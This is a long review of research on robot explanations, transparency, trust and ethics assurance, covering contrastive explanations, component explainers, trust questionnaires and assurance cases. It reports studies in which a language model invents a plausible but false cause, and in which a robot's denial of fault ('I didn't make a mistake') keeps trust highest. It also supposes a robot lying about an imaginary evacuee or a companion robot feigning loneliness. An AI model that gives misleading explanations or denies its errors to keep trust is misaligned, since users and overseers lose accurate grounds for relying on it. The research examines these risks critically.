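- Ann, a colleague with a coffee machine, was not in her office.
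- It preferred using its own card to borrowing one.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

To answer "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the software finds the point in the tree where the two options separate. Everything above that point applies equally to both, so the software drops the goal of getting kitchen coffee and the facts about Ann and the shop. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, assuming the questioner would have asked about those actions if they had been surprising. The two remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. If the questioner names no alternative, the software keeps any factor relevant to at least one alternative the agent could have chosen at that point.

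The log of the 2019 ethical layer could support the same kind of answer. In the earlier example, the robot went to intercept point 2 to stop a person walking into danger. If the person asked why it had not gone to object B as ordered, the robot could answer that going to B would have left them half a metre from danger. An engineer who asked why it had not chosen point 1 would need a different answer, that both points kept the person far enough from danger and point 2 was closer to B.

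### Whether people preferred the shorter answers

Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations. The contrastive explanations were much shorter when the full ones were long. Once full explanations had more than ten factors, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length however long the full one became.

He then recruited people online and analysed 104 of 161 responses, excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. He randomly assigned participants to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Everyone read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. At the end, all participants compared the two kinds of explanation for each scenario.

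Participants preferred the contrastive answer in two scenarios and the full answer in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. The groups that received explanations did not differ significantly in their ratings of quality or level of detail. Those given contrastive answers felt they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.04). If the six tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time. The study also relied on participants' own reports of their understanding and did not test it.

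The result may be mixed because the contrastive answer sometimes addressed an alternative that few people would have had in mind. In one scenario where people preferred the full answer, a drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station. The contrastive answer explained that the drone was not already charging because it had not yet reached the station, but left out the low battery. Winikoff therefore recommends letting users state the alternative themselves.

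The full explanations also contained an error in two drone scenarios, where they gave the drone's task as guiding a first responder instead of delivering supplies.

### Explanations and justifications

An explanation cites what caused a choice. A justification cites the norm or value that the choice upheld, a distinction drawn in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*. For the care robot's decision not to call, the two might be:

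- **Explanation:** "I did not call because I asked whether you wanted help and heard you say no."
- **Justification:** "I did not call because you have the right to refuse help, and there was no emergency, such as a fire, that outweighed your refusal."

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) sets a higher standard for robots that refuse an instruction. Such a robot should justify its refusal by showing why a different decision was not possible and giving both the norm and the reasons for it. The user can then judge whether to overrule the robot, where that is allowed, and what liability this would bring.

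A robot can justify its behavior with a good reason that did not cause the behavior. Suppose its phone connection had failed and it could not call anyone. The user's right to refuse would still justify the absence of a call, but it would not be the cause, and the fault would remain for the next emergency. A true explanation may also fail to justify what the robot did, as with the original fall rule and the unconscious user. An inspector can check an explanation against the log, but to assess a justification, people must also decide whether the norm and its priority are right.

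*Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to produce justifications directly from an agent's ranked rules. In one example, a simulated robot shops for someone who wants glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one. Its rule against leaving with unpaid goods ranks above its rule to bring everything the person wants, so it buys the glasses and leaves the watch.

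When someone asks the program why it did not bring both the watch and the glasses, it constructs the best alternative in which it does, which is to pay for the watch and steal the glasses. It compares the rules broken in each case and answers that taking both would have broken more important rules. It can name those rules if asked. If someone asks why it bought the glasses, it answers that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, since buying only the watch would have been equally good. This is useful in ethical dilemmas because the program does not make up a reason when its rules favored neither choice.

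In an online evaluation, 89 people read dialogues in one of three versions. Those who read the program's answers agreed more strongly that they understood how the robot made decisions than those who read either vague summaries or near-literal translations of the logic. Both alternatives were weak comparisons, and participants again rated their own understanding.

### Showing the robot's goals as it acts

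Dialogue takes time, and a bystander may not know what to ask. *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017) describes a visual tool that shows a robot's decision-making while the robot runs. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) reports a test of such a display, ABOD3, on people who had no training with the robot.

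The robot, R5, was a small tracked vehicle that searched an area for humans. It had six possible goals, called "drives", ranked by priority. They included sleeping to save its battery, detecting a human, avoiding obstacles and roaming. The display showed the drives as a diagram and highlighted each one as it became active. Observers then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher who did not know which group each observer was in scored the answers from 0 to 6.

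| Experiment | Measure | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, 45 people | Average accuracy | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Video, 45 people | Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% |
| Live robot, 55 people | Average accuracy | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Live robot, 55 people | Said they understood the robot's objective | 50% | 89% |

The display nearly doubled accuracy in both experiments, which is stronger evidence that it helped than people's ratings of their own understanding. Scores from the two experiments may not be directly comparable, because the live experiment counted an extra question, although the paper gives the same scale for both. Many people with the display still misunderstood the robot. Some observers with science or engineering degrees thought it was mapping the room or looking for certain colours. In the live experiment, 89% of those with the display said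 they understood the robot's objective, but their average score was well below the maximum, so some were probably overconfident.

Other forms of display may suit people who cannot watch a large screen. Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham (2019) developed an augmented-reality version for phones. The thesis *Using other minds* reports that having the robot speak its internal state aloud also improved observers' understanding.

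Knowing how a robot works can also help people use it. *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency* (Hindemith, 2021) found that people who knew more about the robot's control architecture were significantly better at achieving the goal of an interaction. *SHRIMP* (2026) found that people rated a robot as more transparent when they could see and edit the steps of its plan, though the comparison does not separate the effect of seeing the plan from that of editing it. Some people used the steps to work out how to word their instructions better.

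If a care robot stood still after someone fell, a display of its active goals could show whether it was respecting the person's refusal of help or had no task. But R5's display showed only which drive was active. To inspect an ethical choice, people would also need to see which rule took priority and what it overrode.

### Explaining a robot with many components

The cause of a robot's behaviour often lies outside its decision module. If a robot fails to bring coffee, its plan may have been wrong, an obstacle may have blocked its way, or someone may have left it plugged into its charger. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gives each component its own explainer and adds a selector that selects which explainer to use for each question.

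The system, built on a TIAGo home robot, has five components: planning, navigation, speech, asking people for help and recommending pizza. The explainers for these components use different methods. For example, the speech explainer fills in a fixed sentence, while the explainer for asking for help uses a causal model to work out what would have led to success. If a component has failed or the plan is invalid, a selector chooses the corresponding explainer. Otherwise, a language model chooses one based on the question.

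Love and colleagues created 20 situations with known causes, mostly by changing settings, placing obstacles or inserting faulty plans. Three versions of each task and three questions about each version gave 180 cases. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that read all the logs, and with a system that ran every explainer and used a language model to combine the answers.

| Measure | HEXAR | One language model | All explainers combined |
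|---|---|---|---|
| Named the true cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included false information | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Named the true cause with nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.73 s | 7.86 s | 10.05 s |

The combined system usually found the cause but often added something untrue. When the robot could not move because it was charging, the system correctly identified this cause but incorrectly added that the robot's plan had also been wrong because it had skipped the kitchen. HEXAR gave only the true cause. Its selector chose the right explainer in 179 of the 180 cases.

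Three of the researchers judged the answers without knowing which system had produced them, and they rarely disagreed. The test favours HEXAR in one respect, because each situation had one main cause, in a component the team had built an explainer for. In the fictional investigation of Rose's fall, several faults combined, and a selector that chose only one explainer would have missed some of them. None of the 20 situations involved a choice between ethical rules. An ethical layer would need its own explainer, with access to the options and priorities in the layer's log.

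### When a fluent explanation is false

A language model can write a reasonable explanation for almost any action, whether or not the explanation matches the computation behind that action. The invented planning error shows why this is the main danger of such explanations. The sentence was clear, specific and plausible, so a user would have had no reason to doubt it. The reasoning traces of neural controllers may also fail to match the computation behind their actions.

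Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026), in *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability*, argue that explanations produced after a decision can be rationalisations that hide a model's assumptions. Their example is a robot that misreads a neurodivergent person's behaviour and says it is giving them space because they seemed uncomfortable. The explanation sounds considerate, which makes the mistake harder to notice. Doğan and colleagues want robots to adapt explanations to each user's abilities and background, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this systematically while staying faithful to the model's behaviour.

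How an inspector can check an explanation depends on where it came from:

| Source of the explanation | What can go wrong | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases filled in from the decision record | A belief is false, or a phrase does not match its log entry | Match each phrase to an entry, and each belief to the sensor data |
| A language model rewording the record | It adds, omits or strengthens a claim | Compare every claim with the entries it received |
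| A language model composing an answer from general logs | It names a plausible cause that had no effect | Create faults with known causes and count how often it finds them |
| A program inferring intentions from observed behaviour | Different intentions can produce the same behaviour | Test whether the inferred intentions predict new behaviour |

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Álvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) uses the last method, which is useful when the agent's program cannot be inspected. The method's answers describe how the agent tends to behave, but may not describe how it decides.

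If the decision module is readable, engineers can also test an explanation by changing the belief it cites and running the module again. For example, if the care robot reports that it waited because the user had not agreed to a call, they can change that belief to "assents". If the robot now calls, the belief made a difference. If it still waits, either the explanation was wrong or a second rule also prevented the call, and engineers can tell which from the new log.

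Explanations drawn from the record are therefore better for ethical decisions wherever a record exists. A language model can still make the wording friendlier, as long as the robot stores the original entries with the sentence it spoke.

### Different accounts of the same event

*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) presents a large collection of questions that people would ask household robots, partly so that developers know what data a robot must keep to answer them. The same question can need different answers depending on who asks it.

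After the fall, the user mainly needs to know what will happen next, so the robot might say, "You said no, so I will not call for the next minute." An engineer needs the version of the rule, the conditions that triggered it and the speech recogniser's confidence score for "no". An investigator needs the full log and evidence from outside the robot. The robot's spoken explanation is also evidence, since it may have influenced what the user did next, but it cannot replace the log.

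*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design that adjusts the detail of a robot's explanations to the listener's role and shortens them in an emergency. All the robot's information goes to a central unit that contains a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent and a program for building explanations. The paper's example is a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. When its operator asks why it went to waypoint C instead of B, the rover answers that its sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B, and it could show a picture for the operator to check.

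A nuclear inspector might instead ask, before the rover does anything, "why can't you go to waypoint X?" The agent would test the instruction internally without moving the rover, find that it could not comply, and answer that X is closer to a storage drum than the rover is allowed to go. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built this system. A dry run would test only one instruction in one situation, whereas a model checker can search them all. But an inspector could use the dry run without reading any code.

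## What transparency does to trust and acceptance

Experiments only partly support developers' common hope that a robot able to explain its choices will win people's trust. Winfield and Jirotka made a similar case for recorders.

The results are easier to interpret if we separate trust, trustworthiness and acceptance. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a robot when something could go wrong. Trustworthiness is whether the robot deserves that reliance, and acceptance is people's willingness to have such robots. The user of a care robot may rely on it after a fall because it speaks warmly, even though its speech recogniser often mistakes "yes" for "no". Another user's daughter may know that her mother's robot works well and still not want its camera in the bedroom.

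*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes perceived trustworthiness, the view people form of a partner before relying on it. This view covers the partner's ability, its benevolence (whether it has their interests at heart) and its integrity (whether it follows principles they find acceptable). Most questionnaires measure this perception, so evidence that a robot deserves trust has to come from elsewhere, such as tests, proofs and accident records.

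### How researchers measure moral trust

*Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes a questionnaire for rating humans, robots or even animals. Its second version has 20 words in five groups, which *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists in full.

| Type of trust | Group | Words to rate |
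|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Performance | Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral | Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
| Moral | Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral | Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

People can rate each word from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"), or answer that it does not fit the robot. The "transparent" group measures whether a robot seems candid, not whether anyone can get accurate information about how it decides. A robot that gives fluent but false explanations could score well on all four words.

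According to *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024), the questionnaire began as 62 words from dictionaries, research papers and older scales. Online participants sorted the words, and the developers then tested the scale by having people rate a robot after reading a sentence about its behaviour, and again after reading something new. Ullman and Malle, in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, ran such a test with 798 people, about 25 in each of 32 conditions, and presented it as evidence that trust has separable components. The 2024 paper objects that a scale developed this way may not work when people deal with an actual robot.

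Malle and Ullman agree that the questionnaire needs further validation. HRI Scale Database's *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* (2024) scores the published account of the questionnaire's development at 23% (three of 13 guidelines met), partly because many details are in Ullman's dissertation instead.

Some laboratory results suggest that moral and performance trust respond to different events. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that failures of integrity reduced moral trust more, while failures of competence affected performance trust. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), moral trust fell significantly after a robot let people down (p = 0.003), but performance trust did not (p = 0.07). Technical problems left only 14 participants with usable data in that experiment, so it could easily have missed a real fall in performance trust.

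### Blame for robots that do nothing

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to compare how people judge robots and humans in the same moral dilemma. In two online experiments with 316 people in total, participants expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person to save several, and they blamed robots more than humans for not doing so.

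*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) tested whether this pattern also appears in Japan. In the second experiment, people read about a runaway train carrying four miners. A repairman, or an advanced repair robot, could stop the train by opening a chute, but a fifth miner would fall through it and die. Participants first said whether opening the chute was morally permissible. They then learned what the repairman or robot did, and rated blame on a slider from "no blame at all" to "the most blame possible". The table gives average blame for both countries combined.

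| Decision | Robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chute | 42.4 | 41.2 |
| Did nothing | 23.7 | 14.3 |

People blamed the robot about nine points more than the human for doing nothing, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36). Among people who had said that opening the chute was permissible, the gap was almost 17 points (d = 0.53). But participants still blamed the robot much more for killing one miner than for letting four die, so the result doesn't mean that people want robots to intervene whenever doing so would save more lives.

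The evidence is less consistent across the two countries than the paper's subtitle, "Parallel Blame Judgments", suggests. In this experiment, the difference in blame for inaction was clear in Japan (d = 0.42) but smaller in the US (d = 0.24), where it was not statistically significant on its own. Earlier American studies found larger effects. The first experiment, which gave 503 people in Japan a dilemma about switching a train to another track, produced an effect of d = 0.30. An earlier Japanese study by Komatsu found no such pattern, though its methods differed. The samples in the second experiment also differed in more than nationality, since the Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21 and the Americans were online workers with an average age of 37.

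About 19% of the Japanese participants and 25% of the Americans would not judge the robot, writing, for example, that it was only a machine or that its designers deserved the blame. Komatsu and colleagues left these people out of the comparison, so the averages describe only those who were willing to blame a robot. The people left out may also have views about whether anyone should sell one.

Small changes to a dilemma can reverse what people want a robot to do. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments in which 3,752 people judged a rescue where doing nothing was not an option. They thought better of a robot that saved one innocent victim than of one that saved two people who had caused the accident. A robot programmed simply to save the most lives would have violated their expectations.

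Even for ordinary accidents, findings about blame conflict. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes one study in which people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible for a crash than a human driver. In another, people judged a crash caused by automation more harshly than an equally severe one caused by a person.

The research closest to the care robot's dilemma concerns medication. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force, but not a machine's. They accept both human and robot nurses disobeying orders that might violate a patient's autonomy. People might therefore object if a care robot overrode its user's refusal of help after a fall. If the robot respected the refusal and the user died, the mining experiments suggest that people might blame it more than a human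 carer who had done the same. These studies did not test that exact case, but designers should not assume that a rule people approve in advance will protect the robot from blame afterwards.

### When an explanation restores trust

A robot that has to break one norm to uphold another will disappoint somebody. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 people in total, on what the robot should say afterwards. Justifications that appealed to a norm or value reduced moral disapproval and restored perceived trustworthiness more than plain explanations did, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. The researchers conclude that people can blame a robot for a particular action and still respect its general ability to make decisions.

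People also seem to want moral reasons when a robot refuses an order. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) showed 97 people videos in which someone told a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty or held water or hot coffee. The robot could refuse without a reason, say that the act would be wrong, say that it would probably fail, or give both reasons. Each person chose the best reply in three situations, for a total of 291 choices.

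| Reason in the preferred reply | Choices |
|---|---|
| Moral reason only | 132 |
| Moral reason and inability | 126 |
| No reason | 20 |
| Inability only | 13 |

The preference for a moral reason hardly changed with the seriousness of the act or the difficulty of the movement. Some participants thought that mentioning the robot's weak throwing arm undermined the moral message. Others wanted to know about it to understand what the robot could do. The experiment measured which reply people liked, not whether it made them trust the robot. The participants also already knew the robot's physical limits.

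Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, repeatedly measured players' trust on a scale from 1 to 10 during a 20-minute computer game. Each of 38 players searched a burning building with a robot teammate and needed its help to put out some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot declined to come for 30 seconds because, out of the player's sight, it was helping someone else leave the building. Half the players received only the message "I'm busy," while the other half learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first.

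| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but trust then returned almost to its earlier level. At the end of the game, the difference in trust between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.026). A longer questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, gives a weaker result. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are too similar to be good evidence that the messages differed in effect. The short message was also rather curt, so some of the explanation's benefit may have come from its politeness rather than the information it gave.

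In both of these experiments the robot had a good reason to refuse. Kox and colleagues tested explanations that the listener may not like. Forty-four students each completed two simulated military missions, following a human or robot guide that was supposed to steer them around explosives. In each mission a bomb exploded harmlessly a few metres ahead. The guide then explained either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the bomb, or that it had knowingly chosen the quickest route because time was short. Students rated the guide from 1 to 5, and the average before the explosion was about 4.

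| Perceived quality | Error: before explanation | Error: after explanation | Choice: before explanation | Choice: after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Admitting a fault improved all three ratings, but admitting a deliberate choice improved only perceived ability, and the guide's benevolence rating fell further. The pattern was the same for the human and the robot, although both were characters on a screen and an experimenter secretly controlled the robot.

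This result differs from the finding that justifications repair trust, possibly because the people in the justification experiments were observers, while the students learned that their guide had put them at risk. The guide also appealed to the mission's schedule, which is a weaker reason than a moral norm. Either way, the students had correctly learned that the guide would trade their safety for speed, and they would have been unwise to ignore this on the next mission.

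An explanation also has to be believable coming from whoever gives it. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, asked 292 Americans to imagine that a person or a robot offered them a cookie, in some cases with two dollars for eating it. The speaker explained that the cookies were left over from a meal with friends. Participants rated the plausibility of this story on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.45 when a person told it and 2.75 when a robot did. Those who found the story less plausible trusted the speaker less (β = 0.50, p = 0.006) and suspected worse intentions.

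Lebrun and colleagues measured plausibility but did not vary it directly, so people who already distrusted the speaker may have found the story harder to believe. They expected plausibility to matter more for moral trust than for performance trust, but found no difference. Participants rated the eight trust words so similarly (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, was 0.955) that they may have been reporting one general impression.

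A plausible explanation can also be false. A robot that told the firefighting players about an imaginary evacuee would probably have regained their trust just as well, because they could not check what it said.

### When transparency changes understanding but not trust

More transparency made no measurable difference to trust in the study that tested it most directly. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video of a family healthcare robot that reminds its user to take medicine at 4 pm. The user remembers the time as 5 pm and questions the reminder. In the low-transparency version, the robot only states the time, while in the high-transparency version it explains where the information came from and gives details from its records. The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was.

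Neither change significantly affected ratings for any of the five groups of words in the moral trust questionnaire. Even ratings of "transparent" did not differ significantly (p = 0.748), which suggests that giving people more information does not necessarily make a robot seem more candid.

The extra information did change what people thought had happened. With the less transparent robot, 50% of participants thought the most likely cause was a mistake by the user, such as misremembering the time, and about 5% suspected that someone else had changed the robot's information. With the more transparent robot, the figures were 22% and 35%. The second group had a better chance of noticing that a relative had edited the schedule, by accident or on purpose, which is a benefit that measuring trust alone would not have shown.

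Participants watched a single video and answered on behalf of a fictional user. Someone who lived with the robot for months and saw whether its explanations were right might respond differently.

### Why a higher trust score is a poor target

If developers judge explanations by how much trust they produce, they can end up preferring misleading ones. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, studied a simulated hospital where people could send a robot to deliver medicine or steer it themselves. After each failed delivery, the robot gave one of four types of message. The researchers used the choices of 16 participants, over 60 deliveries each, to estimate how each type of message changed a hidden state of "high" or "low" trust.

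| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial ("I didn't make a mistake") | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Long explanation with the remedy | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Denial was best for keeping trust high, and the long explanation was best for rebuilding it. The study had few participants, so a larger one could change this ranking. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is actually at fault. Denial may also have drawbacks that this model does not capture, since Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that it made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did.

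The experiment's scoring system reveals a deeper problem with high trust. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand always earned 30. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it earned an average of

0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points,

which is 17.5 fewer than steering by hand. The robot would have needed a success rate of about 87% to be worth sending. Yet in the high-trust state, people sent it on every simple delivery and 91% of complex ones, compared with about half of each in the low-trust state. Steering takes more effort, which the points don't reflect, but by the participants' own goal of maximising their score, a message that kept trust high did them harm.

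People can also follow a robot they have good reason to doubt. In the healthcare study, 113 participants chose the robot's time for the medicine and 53 chose the remembered time. Wang and colleagues call this a tendency towards overtrust. The video did not show which time was correct, so following the robot was not necessarily a mistake. But of the 35 people who thought the robot itself was the most likely source of the discrepancy, 16 (46%) still followed it. Among participants who picked one of the two times, 73% chose the robot's with low transparency and 63% with high transparency. This difference was in the desirable direction but was not statistically significant.

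Earlier experiments with physical robots found stronger cases. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues filled a building with artificial smoke and sounded the alarm. All 26 participants followed a robot guide, although half had just seen it navigate badly. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues found that a home robot's errors lowered people's ratings of its reliability and trustworthiness but had little effect on whether they complied with its odd requests. People can therefore report distrust of a robot on a questionnaire and still do what it asks.

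A better aim is calibrated trust, which Papagni (2022), in *Explainable artificial agents*, defines as "not too much, not too little". By this standard, a fall in trust can be a success, and Kox and colleagues describe such a fall as a sensible response to a robot that malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly.

Suppose a care robot gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and its user can find the right course whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation. If a persuasive explanation leads her to accept everything, she does the right thing 80 times. Now suppose the robot also reports how sure it is of what it heard and saw, and she accepts 76 of the right recommendations and only 5 of the wrong ones. Her reliance on the robot drops from 100% to 81%, but she does the right thing 91 times, by accepting 76 right recommendations and rejecting 15 wrong ones. This invented example shows why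 an experiment should record separately how often people follow a robot when it is right and when it is wrong.

Few of the experiments on explanation allow this comparison. The firefighting robot, for example, always refused for a good reason. To test calibration, Webb and colleagues would have needed a second robot that refused for a bad reason, and a way for players to discover the difference. An explanation would have worked if it restored trust in the first robot and lowered it in the second.

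### Whether people want such robots at all

Some people object to a machine making moral decisions, even if it makes them well. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found this aversion in studies of driving, legal, medical and military decisions, partly because people think machines lack a complete mind. Explaining a robot's rules more clearly would not remove that objection, and might strengthen it by reminding people that a program is making the choice.

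*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* argues that this aversion applies only to some decisions by machines, and that people object when a machine forces medicine on a patient but not when it protects the patient's autonomy. This makes the content of the rules at least as important for acceptance as the quality of the explanations.

People may also approve of an ethical rule for other people's machines but not want it in their own. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed Americans about self-driving cars that face an unavoidable crash. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted other people to buy such cars, but they themselves preferred a car that would always protect its passengers. They were also less willing to buy a self-driving car if the law required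 it to sacrifice passengers to save more people.

If manufacturers publish how their cars weigh passengers against pedestrians, buyers can pick the car that favours them, and cars that follow the rule most people call moral may sell poorly. Manufacturers could avoid this by hiding the rule, but that would deceive buyers.

*Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (De Freitas, Anthony and colleagues, 2020) questions how much such dilemmas matter in practice, arguing that a real car would rarely face one and would struggle to recognise it or act on it precisely. The surveys also asked what people would buy at a time when almost nobody could buy such a car. The split between approving of a rule and wanting to live under it could still arise with home robots, and there it would not depend on a rare accident. A family might agree that care robots in general should respect a refusal of help, but want their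 own father's robot to call an ambulance even if he refused one.

Broad surveys suggest that acceptance of self-driving cars is low but can grow. The motoring organisation AAA reported in early 2025 that 13% of US drivers would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year before, while about six in ten were afraid to. A single question of this kind cannot separate doubts about the technology from objections to the rules it follows. Better engineering and evidence of safety could address the doubts, but addressing the objections would require changing the rules or leaving the decision to a person.

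The choice of participants also matters, because most of the answers in these experiments came from students, online workers and members of survey panels, few of whom would have depended on a robot for medicine or for help after a fall. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* proposes involving people in deciding what a trust questionnaire should ask. Care-home residents might add questions that the 20 words don't cover, such as whether they could tell the robot to leave the room.

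## How ethical assurance differs from ordinary software assurance

Someone has to decide whether a robot may be sold or placed in a care home before its users can report what living with it is like. Engineers support that decision with assurance, which means giving people good grounds for confidence in some property of a system, usually its safety. Suppose a care robot's arm must never press on a person with more than 100 newtons. The engineers agree this limit with the customer and the regulator. They then list what could go wrong, such as a faulty force sensor, add safeguards, and measure the force in repeated tests.

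An assurance case, or safety case when the property is safety, arranges the results as an argument. The main claim is at the top, more specific claims support it, and evidence supports those. According to *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022), Britain's offshore industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, and regulators in defence, aviation and health care often rely on them before approving a system. The argument gives reasons to believe its main claim, but new evidence can overturn it.

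### Where ethical requirements differ

People agree that a robot shouldn't have a crushing grip, but they disagree about how it should treat them, and better engineering can't determine who is right. For example, a woman who lives alone may want the robot to treat her refusal of help after a fall as final, while her son, who pays for the robot, may want it to call him anyway.

Ethical assurance also has to cover different harms. Safety engineers look mainly for injuries, but a robot can do other kinds of harm, even when every part of it works. If it follows its user into the bathroom because people often fall there, it may detect every fall and still humiliate her. A companion robot that says it gets lonely when its user goes out is deceiving her, and may make her feel she should stay at home. Carmakers have a standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without any fault, but Porter and colleagues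 note that such methods tend to start from physical harm. They consider it an open question how to measure psychological harm or invasions of privacy, and how much of either people should tolerate.

Ethical tests often have no agreed right answer. A force of 101 newtons clearly fails the arm test, but if an actor playing a fallen user groans and mutters "leave me be", reasonable people will disagree about whether the robot should call for help. Asking experts only partly solves this, since the ethicists who tested GenEth's principles disagreed on some dilemmas. Testers can still find some faults by comparing pairs of cases. For example, a robot that accepts a refusal in one accent but ignores the same words in another has a fault, whichever response was right.

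For many ethical requirements, the reason for an action matters as well as the action. Two robots might both lower their voices to remind a user about incontinence pads while she has guests, one because it has a rule about private matters and the other because its battery is low and it is saving power. A test that records only volume would pass both, but once the second robot has charged, it would give the reminder loudly enough for the guests to hear.

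Norms also vary between places and can change after approval. A care home might welcome a robot that touches a resident's shoulder to wake him, while the family next door might find this offensive. If a user develops dementia, her refusal of help may carry less legal and moral weight than it did when the manufacturer tested the robot, so the approved rule can become wrong for her even though the code has not changed.

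Finally, the people affected by a robot's decision need to see the basis for it. A passenger can rely on a car's brakes without knowing how their software works. But if a robot in a care home reports a resident to a nurse for skipping lunch, the resident has a fair claim to know why it did so and who chose the rule, because otherwise she can't contest the decision.

### The view that this is ordinary assurance with more requirements

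An engineer could accept all these examples and still see ethical assurance as ordinary assurance with more requirements. Software teams once treated security and ease of use as extras, then learned to specify and test them. Porter and colleagues call safety a subset of ethics because avoiding harm is an ethical concern, so engineers who assure safety are already assuring part of ethics. The differences are also a matter of degree, because ordinary assurance faces similar problems. People disagree about how many road deaths are acceptable, a mumbled word has no certain transcription, and accident investigators look closely at why a brake failed.

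Ethical rules can largely be verified in the same way as other software requirements. Once people have written a rule about falls, a model checker can search for violations without information about why the rule matters. The tools for SLEEC rules came from ordinary software engineering, and hazard analysis, run-time monitors and assurance cases transfer with modest changes.

Ethical assurance resembles ordinary software assurance much less in validation than in verification. A regulator can study injuries, set one limit on the force of a robot's arm and apply it in every home, but no such study can establish how much privacy a woman should give up so that help reaches her ten minutes sooner. She has a claim to take part in that decision, but not in decisions about the arm's force sensor. This gap may narrow if researchers agree on how to measure humiliation or dependence, because regulators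 could then set limits on those too. But such limits would not settle a conflict between her privacy and her safety, or between her wishes and her son's.

### An ethics assurance case for a robo-taxi

Porter and colleagues have designed a template for an assurance case to address such conflicts directly. Its top claim is that using a particular system for its intended purpose and in its intended setting will be ethically acceptable, which they define as a use that affected people could not reasonably reject. This definition comes from the social contract tradition in philosophy, which justifies rules by whether free and equal people would agree to them. An objection must be reasonable to defeat the claim, since anyone can object to anything.

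Five kinds of supporting claim lie below the top one:

- **Beneficence:** each group that is supposed to benefit really does.
- **Non-maleficence:** the system causes no unjustified harm, whether physical, psychological, economic or social.
- **Respect for autonomy:** it does not manipulate or deceive people, it responds to the features of a situation that they would want it to respond to, they can consent or opt out, and they can stop it.
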